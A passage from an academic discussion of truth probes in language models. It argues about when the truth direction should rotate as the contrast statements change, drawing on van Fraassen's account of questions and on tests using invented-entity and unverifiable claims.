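All of this assumes that the foils belong to the same question. Some do not, and that is the best objection to demanding full stability. Van Fraassen gives the example of asking someone, "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or did you wear the white one?" A person who wore no hat would say "Neither", which van Fraassen calls a correction because it denies something the question presupposes.

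The statement "Norminsk is in Jamoates" is about invented places, so it does not fit the labels "true" and "false". Using such statements as the foil changes the question from "true or false?" to "true or not true?". The direction that best separates the classes could then rotate even if the model answered both questions consistently. Harding's framework also implies that the property under study changes, because it assumes that each input has a correct distribution over a fixed set of labels, and invented statements require different labels.

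The relabelling experiments deliberately change what counts as true. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, the first version of the study by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), defines stability as robustness to changes in the "operational definition of truth". Some rotation of the truth direction is appropriate after such a change.

The objection needs a limit, or it could be used to excuse any failure. One reasonable rule is that a foil keeps the question the same if all its statements are false and the model can be expected to know this. Ordinary falsehoods, false negations and false conjunctions about easy facts qualify. So do false answers given on instruction, if they are labeled for truth rather than honesty. Invented statements do not qualify. Whether fictional statements do depends on whether "true" includes truth within a story, which the researcher has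 to decide before fitting the probe.

Claims that no model could verify could help determine what a direction measures when it is fitted against statements about invented entities. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using claims such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" to test calibration, or how well a probe's confidence matches the evidence available to the model. This claim uses familiar words and is either true or false, but no model could have evidence of which. If the direction scores such claims as high as known truths, it is probably responding to familiar names. If it scores them as low as the statements about invented entities, it may be responding to whether the model has any evidence for the claim.

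If changing the foil changes the question, the direction can be expected to rotate, but the probe should still answer the new question correctly. "Paris is in Japan" is not true, whether the probe is meant to separate true statements from false ones or from all statements that are not true. In the two-axis example, the probe fitted only against invented-entity statements labels most ordinary falsehoods true, so it fails on both questions.
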